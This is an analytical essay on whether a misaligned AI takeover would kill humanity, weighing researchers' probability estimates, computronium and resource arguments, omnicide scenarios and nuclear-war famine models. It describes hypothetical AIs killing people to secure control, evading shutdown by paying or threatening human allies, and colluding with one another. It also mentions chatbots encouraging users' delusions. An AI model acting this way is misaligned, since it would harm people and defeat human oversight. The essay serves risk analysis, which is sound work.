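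Christiano thinks blocked sunlight would account for only a small part of what an AI would give up by sparing people. Industry that grew as fast as possible would wreck the climate first, so an AI that wanted people to survive would have to slow down. He guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and estimates that killing people would gain the AI a total of between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.

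A delay has a lasting cost because the universe is expanding. Distant galaxies are receding so fast that nothing sent from here can ever reach them, and the boundary, now about 16.5 billion light years away, moves inwards by about one light year each year. A sphere of that size loses

3 / (1.65 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

of its volume when its radius shrinks by a light year. Waiting a year would therefore cost an AI about one part in 5.5 billion of everything it could ever reach. Waiting a month would cost 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, well within Christiano's range.

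Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). (Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how to prevent AI systems from causing harm.) He notes that keeping people alive takes fewer resources than keeping the Earth habitable. An AI might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived on in shelters. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build the shelters, pause to move people in, and then continue expanding.

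A rough calculation suggests the pause could be short. Suppose machines weighing 10 kilograms per square metre already cover half the land, for a total of 7.5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms. If each person needs ten tonnes of shelter, including equipment to supply food and air, shelters for everyone would weigh 8 × 10¹³ kilograms, or about 11 per cent as much as the machines. An industry that doubles every year grows by that much in under two months, and one that doubles every month does so in four or five days.

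Greenblatt expects that growing mainly in space and leaving the Earth intact would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. He also considers "uploading", which means scanning people's brains and running them as software. He thinks this could take about a trillionth of the AI's resources or less, although many people would regard it as death.

The losses from sparing people are this small only for an extremely patient AI. If an AI values everything 5 per cent less for each year it has to wait, it loses 0.4 per cent of what it cares about by waiting a month. That is nearly 300 million times as much as it loses in galaxies, and a very slight concern for people would no longer be enough to make it spare them. Greenblatt accepts this, but points out that an impatient AI would also have less reason to attempt a slow takeover and might be more willing to make a deal with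 people.

### Christiano's reasons for expecting deaths

Christiano's estimate of 50 per cent comes mostly from reasons other than indifference. He lists four ways in which an AI might end up killing humanity, and considers the last one less likely than any of the others:

1. Powerful AIs fight one another, and each has to grow quickly or seize people's resources to win. Christiano considers this the most likely.
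2. A fairly weak AI kills people during the takeover, perhaps by carrying out threats or because it can't otherwise be sure of winning.
3. An AI wants something besides resources that is incompatible with human survival. It might be in a hurry, dislike people, or care about turning the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.
4. An AI doesn't care about people at all, and kills them incidentally while using their resources.

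The first reason works because a delay that barely sets AIs back as a group can be disastrous for one of them. If two rival AIs each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people, its industry ends up half the size of its rival's. If their industry doubles every year instead, a month's pause leaves it only about 6 per cent smaller. An agreement to wait would solve the problem, but rivals at war may not be able to make one. Soares thinks long fights over resources are less likely, because he expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

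The second reason depends on the balance of power. An AI that is only slightly stronger than humanity might find a deadly pandemic useful, but a much stronger one could take control without killing many people. In a discussion of his estimates, Greenblatt took some comfort from human coups, which usually kill a small share of the country's population. The comparison is weak because coup leaders usually need people to govern and to keep the economy running, and an AI with capable robots would not need them for either.

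The third reason includes a version of the computronium scenario that the physics doesn't make less likely. If an AI specifically wanted to turn the Earth into a computer, perhaps because its training had somehow left it with that goal, material that was easier to obtain elsewhere would be no substitute. Nothing suggests that this goal is common, though, and most of the danger on Christiano's list is unrelated to it.

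### Greenblatt's estimates

Based on considerations like these, Greenblatt estimates about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction if misaligned AIs take over, including 15 percentage points from industrial expansion. He also estimates that, on average, about half of all people alive would die in a takeover. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, so these figures are one author's guesses.

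For industrial expansion, he reasons as follows:

1. There is an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else would reward them.
2. There is a 20 per cent chance that a small motive isn't enough, for instance because the AIs are impatient, are racing one another, or never get round to acting on it. So far, people are safe from industrial expansion in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68 per cent of cases.
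3. There is perhaps a 30 per cent chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. This lowers the 20 per cent in the previous step to 15, so people are safe in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72 per cent of cases.
4. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all. That brings the remaining 28 per cent down to about 25, which is the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. In 15 of those 25 cases, it kills everyone.

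He then adds a 4 per cent chance of extinction because the AIs actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. Treating the three causes as independent gives a total of

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22 per cent,

which he rounds up to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. Average deaths are therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 per cent.

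Greenblatt doesn't explain why everyone dies in 15 of the 25 cases rather than in 5 or 24. His definitions also affect the result. Someone counts as dead if an AI changes them into a very different person without their consent, but not if they agree to be uploaded. He counts the outcome as extinction only if the last deaths come within 300 years of the takeover.

The first figure, the 85 per cent chance of at least a small motive, matters most. In the discussion, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would be slightly kind at roughly 50 per cent and said that trade was more important. If trade provided a motive 70 per cent of the time, independently of kindness, the chance of at least one motive would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.3), or 85 per cent. A sceptical reader who commented on the notes put the chance for all such motives together at 10 to 15 per cent at most. The table shows how much changing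 this figure affects the result if the rest of step 3 stays the same.

| View | Chance of at least a small motive | Chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 85% | 28% |
| Kindness alone, without trade | 50% | 57% |
| Sceptical reader, upper figure | 15% | 87% |

The disagreement about whether people would survive is therefore mostly about what the AI would want, and much less about factories or sunlight.

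### Would an AI care a little about people?

Christiano's main evidence is that humans care a little about weaker creatures. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of weak beings. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving wild places, or on honouring gods that most other people don't believe in. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and he finds it odd to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind than humans.

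Yudkowsky replies that human kindness has particular causes. For example, human ancestors lived in small groups, traded favours and used empathy to predict one another. AIs have a different history, so they would probably not develop the same kindness. Christiano, however, argues that if many such causes separately push humans towards kindness, it is probably not a rare accident. AIs also have causes of their own, since developers train them to imitate people and reward them for treating people well.

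One difference between evolution and AI training does trouble Christiano. Evolution shaped human feelings before humans were clever enough to see through them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness often lowered the AI's score, training might eventually remove it. He thinks this could lower the chance that an AI is slightly kind to 50 per cent or somewhat less, but not close to zero.

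In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even real concern for people could turn out badly. An AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might count all animals equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. It might preserve people only after editing them, much as a kind conservationist with enough power might edit nature to remove agonising parasites. They offer these outcomes as illustrations rather than predictions, to show that there are many ways to care a little about people and that few of them would give people a good life.

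That is a serious objection to the hope that people would flourish, but a weaker one to the claim that they would survive. As Christiano says, someone who tries to help others and learns that they hate the plan can try something else. People don't need a complete theory of what is good for a stranger to know that the stranger doesn't want to die. An AI that worried about getting human wishes wrong could also leave people alone.

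In that exchange, Soares moved some way towards Christiano's view. He became more open to the possibility that an AI would keep existing people alive and change them in ways it preferred, rather than kill them. He also said he wasn't sure whether his confidence in the pessimistic view was above 90 per cent. The two still disagree a great deal.

Current AI systems are usually considerate, but this does little to settle the question, because training rewards them for appearing considerate. The supplement also warns against treating an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time as "95 percent nice".

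### A share of the budget, or a preference that loses

Even an AI that would rather people lived might not use any of its resources to spare them. One critic of Greenblatt's notes argues that caring slightly about something doesn't automatically mean giving it a small share of resources. The critic's example is a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. If the two cost the same, she buys only peaches rather than spending 1 per cent of her money on apples.

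The difference depends on the shape of the AI's goal. Suppose it divides total resources R between people, who get x, and everything else, which gets y, and tries to maximise

w ln x + (1 − w) ln y.

The best choice is x = wR, so people get a fixed share w however rich the AI becomes. This follows from the logarithms, which make each extra unit spent on the same thing worth less than the one before. If w is a billionth, that share would probably be enough.

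Now suppose instead that the AI's satisfaction rises in direct proportion to its resources, and that it gets a fixed bonus B if people survive. If survival costs a fraction c of its resources, it spares people only when

B > cR.

As the AI's possible resources grow, the bonus for sparing people stays the same, but the AI gives up more by sparing them. The same AI might spare people if it were confined to one Solar System but kill them if it could reach billions of galaxies.

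In a comment on Greenblatt's notes, a reader imagines an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. This AI would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing all eight billion people. By a common estimate, about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If each has 100 billion stars, a year's delay would lose some 360 billion stars, so the AI would wait only about 12 minutes to save everyone on Earth.

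Greenblatt answers that by a small motive he means one that leads the AI to accept a small loss in the decisions it actually faces, not a preference it always sets aside for something better. He thinks such motives are fairly natural. Humans often have them, and even fairly committed utilitarians, who think people should do whatever produces the most good, probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain an extra galaxy.

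This is a good reply, but it makes his 85 per cent harder to justify. A person who refuses to kill for a galaxy is usually following something like a rule against killing, not weighing eight billion lives against a number of stars, so she would still refuse if the galaxy had more stars than she expected. An AI might learn a rule like that from human writing, or it might learn only that people are nice to have around, which would save nobody if it preferred the galaxies. The fact that an AI would give up little by sparing people helps only if it has the right kind of concern for them.

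People and organisations are bad at acting on minor priorities unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would take very few resources. Greenblatt thinks an AI could similarly have a slight wish to keep people alive and never act on it, but he considers this unlikely because an AI running a vast industry might be better at handling minor priorities.

### Payment from other civilisations

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them if someone else would pay for it. It might one day meet aliens who valued human life and had something it wanted. It might also store scans of people's brains in case it could sell them to such a buyer. Many people would still call that death, since the bodies would be gone and the scans might sit unused for a billion years.

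A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want, because each expects the other to reason the same way. For example, an AI that wanted paperclips might spare people here in the hope that a kinder civilisation somewhere else was making paperclips in return. Christiano thinks such trade could matter because sparing people would take so few of the AI's resources, and because humans would give up far more than a billionth of a universe to survive. About 60 per cent of Greenblatt's expectation that an AI would have a small motive to spare people comes from trade, and 40 per cent from the AI's own concern for people.

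Soares accepts that aliens might buy stored brain scans, but doubts that this would usually happen. A generous civilisation would have countless things to spend its resources on, and he sees no particular reason for it to choose the former inhabitants of the Earth. The AI would also have to accept this unusual reasoning, or at least take it seriously enough to delay its plans. The chance of such trade may not be negligible, but nobody has any evidence about the buyers, so it is a poor reason for confidence.

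### Would there be survivors?

Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would kill half of humanity on average. That average could mean that every takeover kills half of all people, or that half of takeovers kill everyone and the rest kill almost nobody. In a 2026 reply, John Clark Levin argues that the second pattern is much more likely.

He doubts that people would let AI-run industry kill them by accident. If they saw that the oceans were going to boil, they would fight, and either defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also thinks that defences tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army can protect civilians from a massacre until it loses. He compares the result to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

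Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction of people alive in zoo-like conditions. He gives an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. These figures include futures without an AI takeover. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die on average.

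Levin's two sets of figures are consistent only if nearly every takeover kills more than 1 per cent of people, which is a strong assumption. If the middle group of outcomes kills half of humanity on average, total expected deaths are 0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5, or 33 per cent. Dividing that by 0.37, the combined chance of the two deadlier groups, gives 89 per cent. Greenblatt and Christiano think an AI could take full control and leave most people alive. The airliner comparison doesn't show that they are wrong, because an AI, unlike the forces in a crash, could have preferences about whether people survive. Levin's point about resistance is stronger, but it applies mainly while people can still fight, and it depends on their seeing the danger in time.

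Freitas-Groff (2023) had earlier reached a conclusion closer to Greenblatt's. He compared advanced AI with various classes of past events and found that the expected degree of AI control over the world was far higher than the chance of human extinction. He described the exercise as rough and the choice of events as subjective.

Levin also questions whether a rogue AI would calculate how much it would lose by sparing people. Current systems that defy their users often seem to have slipped into a confused or malicious role, and he expects advanced ones to have some of the same faults. That description is too general, since the Hugging Face attackers were pursuing a fairly clear aim. But if an AI did act this way, it might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so, and it would make no difference how little it would lose by sparing them.

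## Is the scenario science fiction, and does the extinction argument need it?

Part of the computronium scenario comes from a novel, Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937), in which civilisations surround their suns with structures to trap the light. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who later acknowledged taking the idea from Stapledon, published a short paper in 1960 on how astronomers might detect such a civilisation by its infrared glow. Neither man was thinking about turning planets into computers.

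Engineers added that part. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would succeed humans. In "Pigs in Cyberspace", an essay from the early 1990s, he pictured them spreading from Earth and turning the matter they reached into ever better computers. In late 1997, during discussions of planet-sized computers known as "Jupiter brains", the computer scientist Robert Bradbury proposed the Matrioshka brain, a set of nested shells of computers around a star, each running on the waste heat of the shell inside it. He had a detailed manuscript by July 1999.

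Charles Stross then took the idea back into fiction with "Lobsters" (2001), a story whose hero wants to dismantle the Moon and Mars to build Matrioshka brains. It became the first chapter of his novel *Accelerando* (2005), in which computers eventually replace much of the inner Solar System and the remaining humans live in floating cities on Saturn.

So the sphere around the Sun appeared first in fiction, but the computers were an engineering idea before novelists used them. People who worry about AI can't have got the scenario from *Accelerando*, because Yudkowsky's glossary entry on computronium appeared four years before the novel. Minsky's machine for proving the Riemann hypothesis is harder to date. Moravec looked forward to this future and thought of the machines as humanity's children, whereas later writers on AI risk asked what would happen if the machines didn't care about people.

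### The charge that it is a trope

Critics say that no observation could refute the scenario, and that people who argue about it neglect the harm AI does now. These objections are more serious than its resemblance to a novel. In March 2023 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors objected to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They thought that fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse distracted from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. Bender and Alex Hanna developed the argument in their book *The AI Con* (2025), which treats promises of paradise and predictions of doom as forms of the same hype.

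*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three visions of AI as "imaginaries", each with its own implications for policy. One comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Soares now heads. In another, intelligence, energy and abundance reinforce one another until nobody lacks anything. In the third, communities design a more just future together. The comparison helps explain how such visions influence politics, but it can't show which of them is likely.

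In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock disputes the scenario's plot. "AI would prefer space, which is ultimately boundless," he writes, and it would have no reason to compete with people for a wet planet. He also thinks people are too useful to kill, since they already work late into the night building server farms, chip factories and power stations. But he overstates how well space suits computers, which are hard to cool in a vacuum, and an AI could want both space and the Earth. His argument about usefulness holds only while robots are worse than people at building things.

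The complaint that nothing could refute the scenario has some merit. On Clearer Thinking, Soares argued that an AI's good behaviour in training is no evidence either way. Early humans ate fairly well and had plenty of children, so an observer might have concluded that they cared about reproduction, and would not have foreseen birth control. Similarly, one would expect a chatbot to be helpful whether its developers had succeeded or it had strange drives that happened to fit its training. Soares therefore looks for cases where the two theories differ, such as chatbots that keep inventing court cases after users tell them not to, and chatbots that encourage a user's delusions even though they can explain why that is wrong.

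This is a reasonable way to proceed, but if such failures count as evidence of strange drives, their absence has to count against them. Suppose someone starts out 50 per cent confident that AIs have strange drives. She thinks the failures would have a 90 per cent chance of appearing if they do, and a 60 per cent chance if they don't. Seeing the failures raises her confidence to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60 per cent,

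and not seeing them would lower it to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20 per cent.

Soares expects developers to eventually hide such problems without solving them. If he is right, a clean record would be weaker evidence of safety, but it would be worthless only if the failures were also worthless as evidence. The physical claims are easier to test. Calculations about waste heat and dismantling Mercury could have supported the whole scenario, but they count against parts of it.

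Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Their survey experiments, published in 2025, involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The experiments measured only opinions, though, and a parliament with limited time for AI could still spend it on the wrong problem.

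The scenario's resemblance to science fiction is very little evidence for or against it. H. G. Wells wrote about a time machine in 1895 and atomic bombs in 1914. Only the bombs now exist, and nobody could have predicted that from the fact that both ideas appeared in novels.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that some stories about AI are far more detailed than the evidence warrants, but reply that parts of them have support from elsewhere. For example, research on industrial accidents and connected infrastructure shows how small failures spread. But it doesn't show that a failure could spread until everyone was dead, and that claim needs separate evidence.

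### Vivid stories and likely ones

Fiction can still mislead people about probability. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group's average estimate was about three times higher because the invasion made the break easier to imagine, even though the second event could happen only if the first did.

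A planet that turns into a computer is likewise easier to picture than an AI that takes control and uses it in some unspecified way, but each added detail also has to come true. If the full scenario needs five further steps after a takeover, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

People who try to explain the danger are asked how AI could kill everyone, and any specific answer is unlikely to be right. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives five stories in answer to this question and presents them as possibilities that people can avoid. Some of the details already look doubtful. In one story, humanoid robots become commonplace from 2027 and make up perhaps 2 per cent of the human-shaped figures in big cities. A city of ten million people would need about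 200,000 of them, twice Forethought's upper estimate of how many humanoid robots had ever been produced. If the robots arrive in 2040 instead, the story's dates will be wrong, but its main idea might still be right.

### Who means it as a forecast?

Soares and Yudkowsky mean the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) as a forecast of what will happen if the builders use anything like present methods. Soares complained on the Clearer Thinking podcast that people mishear him as warning of a tiny risk. He expects people to die as a side effect of the AI's construction projects, as ants die when people build a skyscraper.

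They are much less committed to any particular sequence of events. The book tells a long story about an AI called Sable, but only as an example of how things might go. On the podcast, Soares said he could tell stories in which people have less than two years left and others in which they have 12. In a statement quoted in *The Stories We Govern By*, MIRI says it expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations". That forecast would be true if the AI attacked people directly and never made any computronium.

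*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes something close to surface conversion. In the darker of its two endings, an AI kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030. Data centres and laboratories later cover the Earth, and satellites made from planetary material circle the Sun. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the scenario's strangest detail, engineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves" and sit in offices approving of everything the AI does. The AI's motive matters more here. By 2030 its factories and solar panels are spreading across prairies and icecaps, and it releases the weapons because the remaining people are in the way of further growth.

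Amadori and colleagues collected statements from many experts about losing control of superintelligent AI. In those that mention resources, the AIs take much less than a planet. Connor Leahy and his co-authors, for instance, suggest that AIs short of energy could take over the electricity grid, which would be enough to bring down civilisation. The physicist Max Tegmark mentions how much a clump of matter could compute, but only as the ultimate limit on how far AI could improve.

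Some people expect data centres across much of the Earth without predicting a takeover. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in the documentary *iHuman* (2019) that he thought it fairly likely that solar panels and data centres would cover the planet's entire surface. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on Theo Von's podcast *This Past Weekend* in July 2025 that he guessed data centres would cover a lot of the world over time. He added that they might go into space instead, perhaps as a Dyson sphere.

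These were passing remarks in interviews, with no calculations to support them. Taken literally, Sutskever's version would be fatal, because covering the whole planet with black panels would make it far too hot. The remarks show that the idea of surface conversion isn't limited to people who fear AI, and that someone can expect it to result from ordinary business growth.

### Five stories about killing everyone

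Critch and Tsimerman use "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans, and they leave out extinction through falling birth rates. They sort cases first by whether anyone intended to kill, and then by whether the intention belonged to a state, another institution, individuals or an AI. A case that fits several categories goes into the first one it matches. A plan to kill only some people counts as intentional omnicide if nearly everyone dies as a result.

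| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Who dies | Do machines take resources that people need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate work and politics, and solar panels replace farms | Most of the remaining people | Yes, farmland |
| States | Automated drone fleets answer each border violation with a bigger attack | Almost everyone | No |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one company releases pathogens | Most people | No |
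| Individuals | Terrorists and their AI systems rehearse an attack in simulated worlds | Most people or everyone | No |
| AI | Two AI systems win a world war, build an economy that doesn't need people, and use the biosphere as material and fuel | Everyone | Yes, all living things |

None of the stories involves taking the planet apart, so even the most dramatic examples don't need whole-planet conversion. Competition for resources is harder to leave out. The three stories without it mostly leave survivors, deliberately in the company's case, since it has a vaccine for its own staff. The only story in which everyone definitely dies ends with machines harvesting the biosphere.

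Survivors matter a great deal to the arithmetic. Sienicki and Sienicki split the chance of extinction through a particular disaster into two parts:

P(disaster) × (1 − Q),

where Q is the chance that humanity avoids extinction if the disaster happens. They don't supply numbers, but some invented ones show how it works. A pandemic with a 10 per cent chance of happening and a 99 per cent chance of leaving a lasting population adds 0.1 per cent to the chance of extinction. A hostile AI with the same chance of taking over, but only a 20 per cent chance of leaving such a population, adds 8 per cent.

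There is a good reason to give the hostile AI a lower Q. A virus that misses ten thousand people on remote islands doesn't plan a second attempt, but an AI that wanted those people dead could send drones the following year. (RAND's study of extinction by nuclear war, pathogens and climate manipulation is largely about how hard it is to reach such people.)

### Killing to secure a takeover

An AI might kill people simply because they could stop it. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs wouldn't need to be cleverer than people to win such a fight. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. By his estimate, based on a report by Ajeya Cotra, the computers that trained the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American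 armed forces and reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers to run more copies.

Karnofsky thinks that if people tried to unplug the servers, the AIs would find ways round this, for instance by paying or threatening human allies to buy property where they could run safely. He also doubts that having many AIs controlled by rival companies and governments would protect anyone if the AIs cooperated with one another.

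He assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and argues about whether they could. He defines "defeat" as the ability to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so extinction is only one of three possibilities. An AI might settle for containment if it was confident it could keep people contained.

### War and misuse

Critch and Tsimerman's scenario of war between states requires no misaligned AI. Leaders who want to look tough program stricter "red lines" into their drones. When one side's drones retaliate, they cross a more serious red line for the other side, which triggers a larger response. Each leader could call off the drones but would look weak for doing so. The machines can keep fighting after the people they were defending have died. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar danger in present military planning, where automation can leave less time to check whether an apparent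 attack is real.

A war between AI systems that had already escaped human control would be worse for people, since neither side would defend them. Christiano thinks such a war is the most likely way for AI to kill everyone. It could involve rapid industrial growth, but bombs and pathogens would be enough to make it deadly.

With human misuse, the AI may do exactly what its user asks. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen doesn't need an AI with strange goals, so making AIs more obedient would not reduce this risk. The risk depends on how much the AI adds to what the terrorist could already do. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that answering questions well is different from succeeding in a laboratory, so a model's test scores are weak evidence about how many people could make a weapon.

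### Slow displacement

People might also lose power gradually, without any AI trying to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on them. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and household spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even brutal regimes have depended on people, and have tended to collapse when they couldn't meet basic needs.

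If AI did all the work, most people would lose their wages. A government could fund itself by taxing AI companies, so it would have less reason to listen to voters. The companies could use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make it harder for people to vote themselves a share of the profits. Firms and countries that kept humans in charge would fall behind those that didn't.

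Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably but no longer decide anything important, and most of the economy goes into projects such as vast computing infrastructure, for purposes that have nothing to do with them. This would be something like surface computronium, reached through ordinary investment. The humans in *Accelerando* similarly face an economy too fast and strange for them to take part in. In the harsher outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford to live.

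A hectare of wheat might bring in roughly $2,000 a year, while a hectare of solar panels that produces 900 megawatt-hours, at roughly $40 each, brings in $36,000. Solar panels haven't replaced wheat, partly because they cost a lot to build and people need only so much electricity. Also, if too many farms disappeared, bread would become expensive and growing wheat would pay again. That protects people only while they can afford bread. An AI economy with unlimited demand for electricity would raise the value of the land, but people would starve because they had lost their incomes and nobody had replaced that money.

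*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. This is open to doubt, because a country where most voters had lost their jobs might well interrupt AI's progress, and those voters would still have the vote for some time. Kulveit and colleagues answer that pressure from competitors and the wealth of AI companies would wear down such resistance. This might happen in many countries, but it would have to happen in all of them before everyone was at risk.

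Even then, extinction would require more than poverty. Feeding everyone would take a tiny share of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, so one government, charity or billionaire could keep many people alive. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that extinction is plausible, and their argument supports a permanent loss of control more strongly.

Stock describes a faster ending to the same kind of dependence, although he doesn't believe in it. A superintelligence spends a hundred years making itself useful until it runs the transport, factories, homes and power grids, and then one day it switches itself off. This would kill an enormous number of people, but some would probably survive if anyone still knew how to farm by hand.

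### Without the computronium

All of these routes to extinction would remain possible even if taking the Earth apart were impossible or pointless. The computronium scenario is therefore an illustration, and the extinction argument would not be much weaker without it.

Removing industrial expansion altogether would weaken the extinction argument much more. Industry would no longer slowly displace people from their land, and in Greenblatt's calculation the chance of extinction after a takeover would fall from about 22 per cent to about 9. Weapons and pathogens tend to leave some survivors, so an AI that relied on them might have to hunt those people down, whereas a climate ruined by industry would reach them without a search.

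## Could people cause human extinction with the means they have now?

People could kill billions with weapons they already have, but killing everyone is much harder. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains in *Extinction of the human species* that a catastrophe would have to reach virtually all humans, in every kind of place they live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. Nuclear war and ordinary global warming would probably fall well short of that. Engineered pathogens are harder to judge. One way of deliberately overheating the planet might work in principle, but nobody seems able to try it.

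### Nuclear war

Nine countries together had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and about 4,012 of those were deployed with missiles and aircraft. The total is far below the 1980s peak of over 70,000. But Kristensen and Korda (2026) count roughly 130 more warheads in military stockpiles than a year earlier in *World nuclear forces*, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

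The explosions in a nuclear war would kill only a small part of humanity, and famine is the larger danger. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2022 estimate by Xia and colleagues that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill over two billion people, and one between the United States and Russia over five billion, nearly all by starvation.

The famine would start with soot from burning cities. Soot is black, so sunlight heats it, and the warm air around it carries it higher. If it reaches the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it can stay there for years and spread around the world. The ground below gets less sunlight and cools, an effect called nuclear winter, and crops fail even in countries that had nothing to do with the war.

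Xia and colleagues ran six versions of such a war through models of the climate, crops and fisheries.

| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads and yield | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
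| India and Pakistan | 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies, Russia and China | 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The model uses food and population figures for 2010, when the countries it covers had 6.7 billion people. In the worst case, the number still alive and fed after two years is therefore

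6.7 − 0.36 − 5.34 = 1.0 billion.

That figure assumes that after the war, countries stop exporting food, people eat half of the grain that would have gone to animals, and each country gives as many people as it can just enough to live on. If people instead shared food equally across the world, wasted none of it and ate all the crops now grown for livestock, there would in principle be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, an amount that could otherwise starve 2.5 billion people.

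A billion survivors isn't a guaranteed minimum either. The count stops at the end of the second year, but in the worst case harvests are lowest in the third and fourth, at about a tenth of normal. It also leaves out the famine that would result from the destruction of roads, ports and power stations alone. Still, wheat in Australia grows about as well as before or slightly worse, and New Zealand suffers less than most countries. Either could feed far more people than humanity needs to recover, unless refugees or a breakdown in trade overwhelmed it.

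Radioactive fallout is the other common reason to think a nuclear war would kill everyone. Fallout is deadly near the explosions, but its radiation drops roughly tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. After two weeks, it is down to about a thousandth of its level at one hour. People far from any target, or with a good shelter, could survive the most dangerous period.

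### How much soot?

Scientists mostly agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth, but they disagree about how much would get there. In work published from 2018, Reisner and colleagues, most of them at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, modelled a regional war and found much less soot and milder effects.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, lists uncertainties about those effects. Modern cities contain different materials from those that burned in the Second World War, and researchers have only poor estimates of how much there is to burn. A blast wave can put out fires as well as start them. Rubble burns differently from standing buildings. Whether the smoke reaches the stratosphere depends on the fire's size and heat and on the moisture in the air, but most models of rising smoke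 leave out the moisture.

These uncertainties multiply, so if the amount of fuel, the share of it that turns to soot and the share of soot that rises high enough are each uncertain by a factor of two, the final figure could be eight times too high or too low. If it were eight times too high, the largest war in the table would produce about 19 million tonnes rather than 150 million, making it more like the second. The National Academies therefore don't think anyone can give precise figures for the consequences of a particular war.

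The review also casts some doubt on Xia and colleagues' largest scenario, which uses 4,400 warheads, more than the nine nuclear-armed countries together now have deployed. The review's own example of a major war uses 2,000, and it says a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it.

On the other hand, large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 lifted smoke into the stratosphere, where it stayed for months. Sunlight heated the smoke and made it rise higher, as the models predict. But those fires burned forests rather than cities, and they put up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war in the table.

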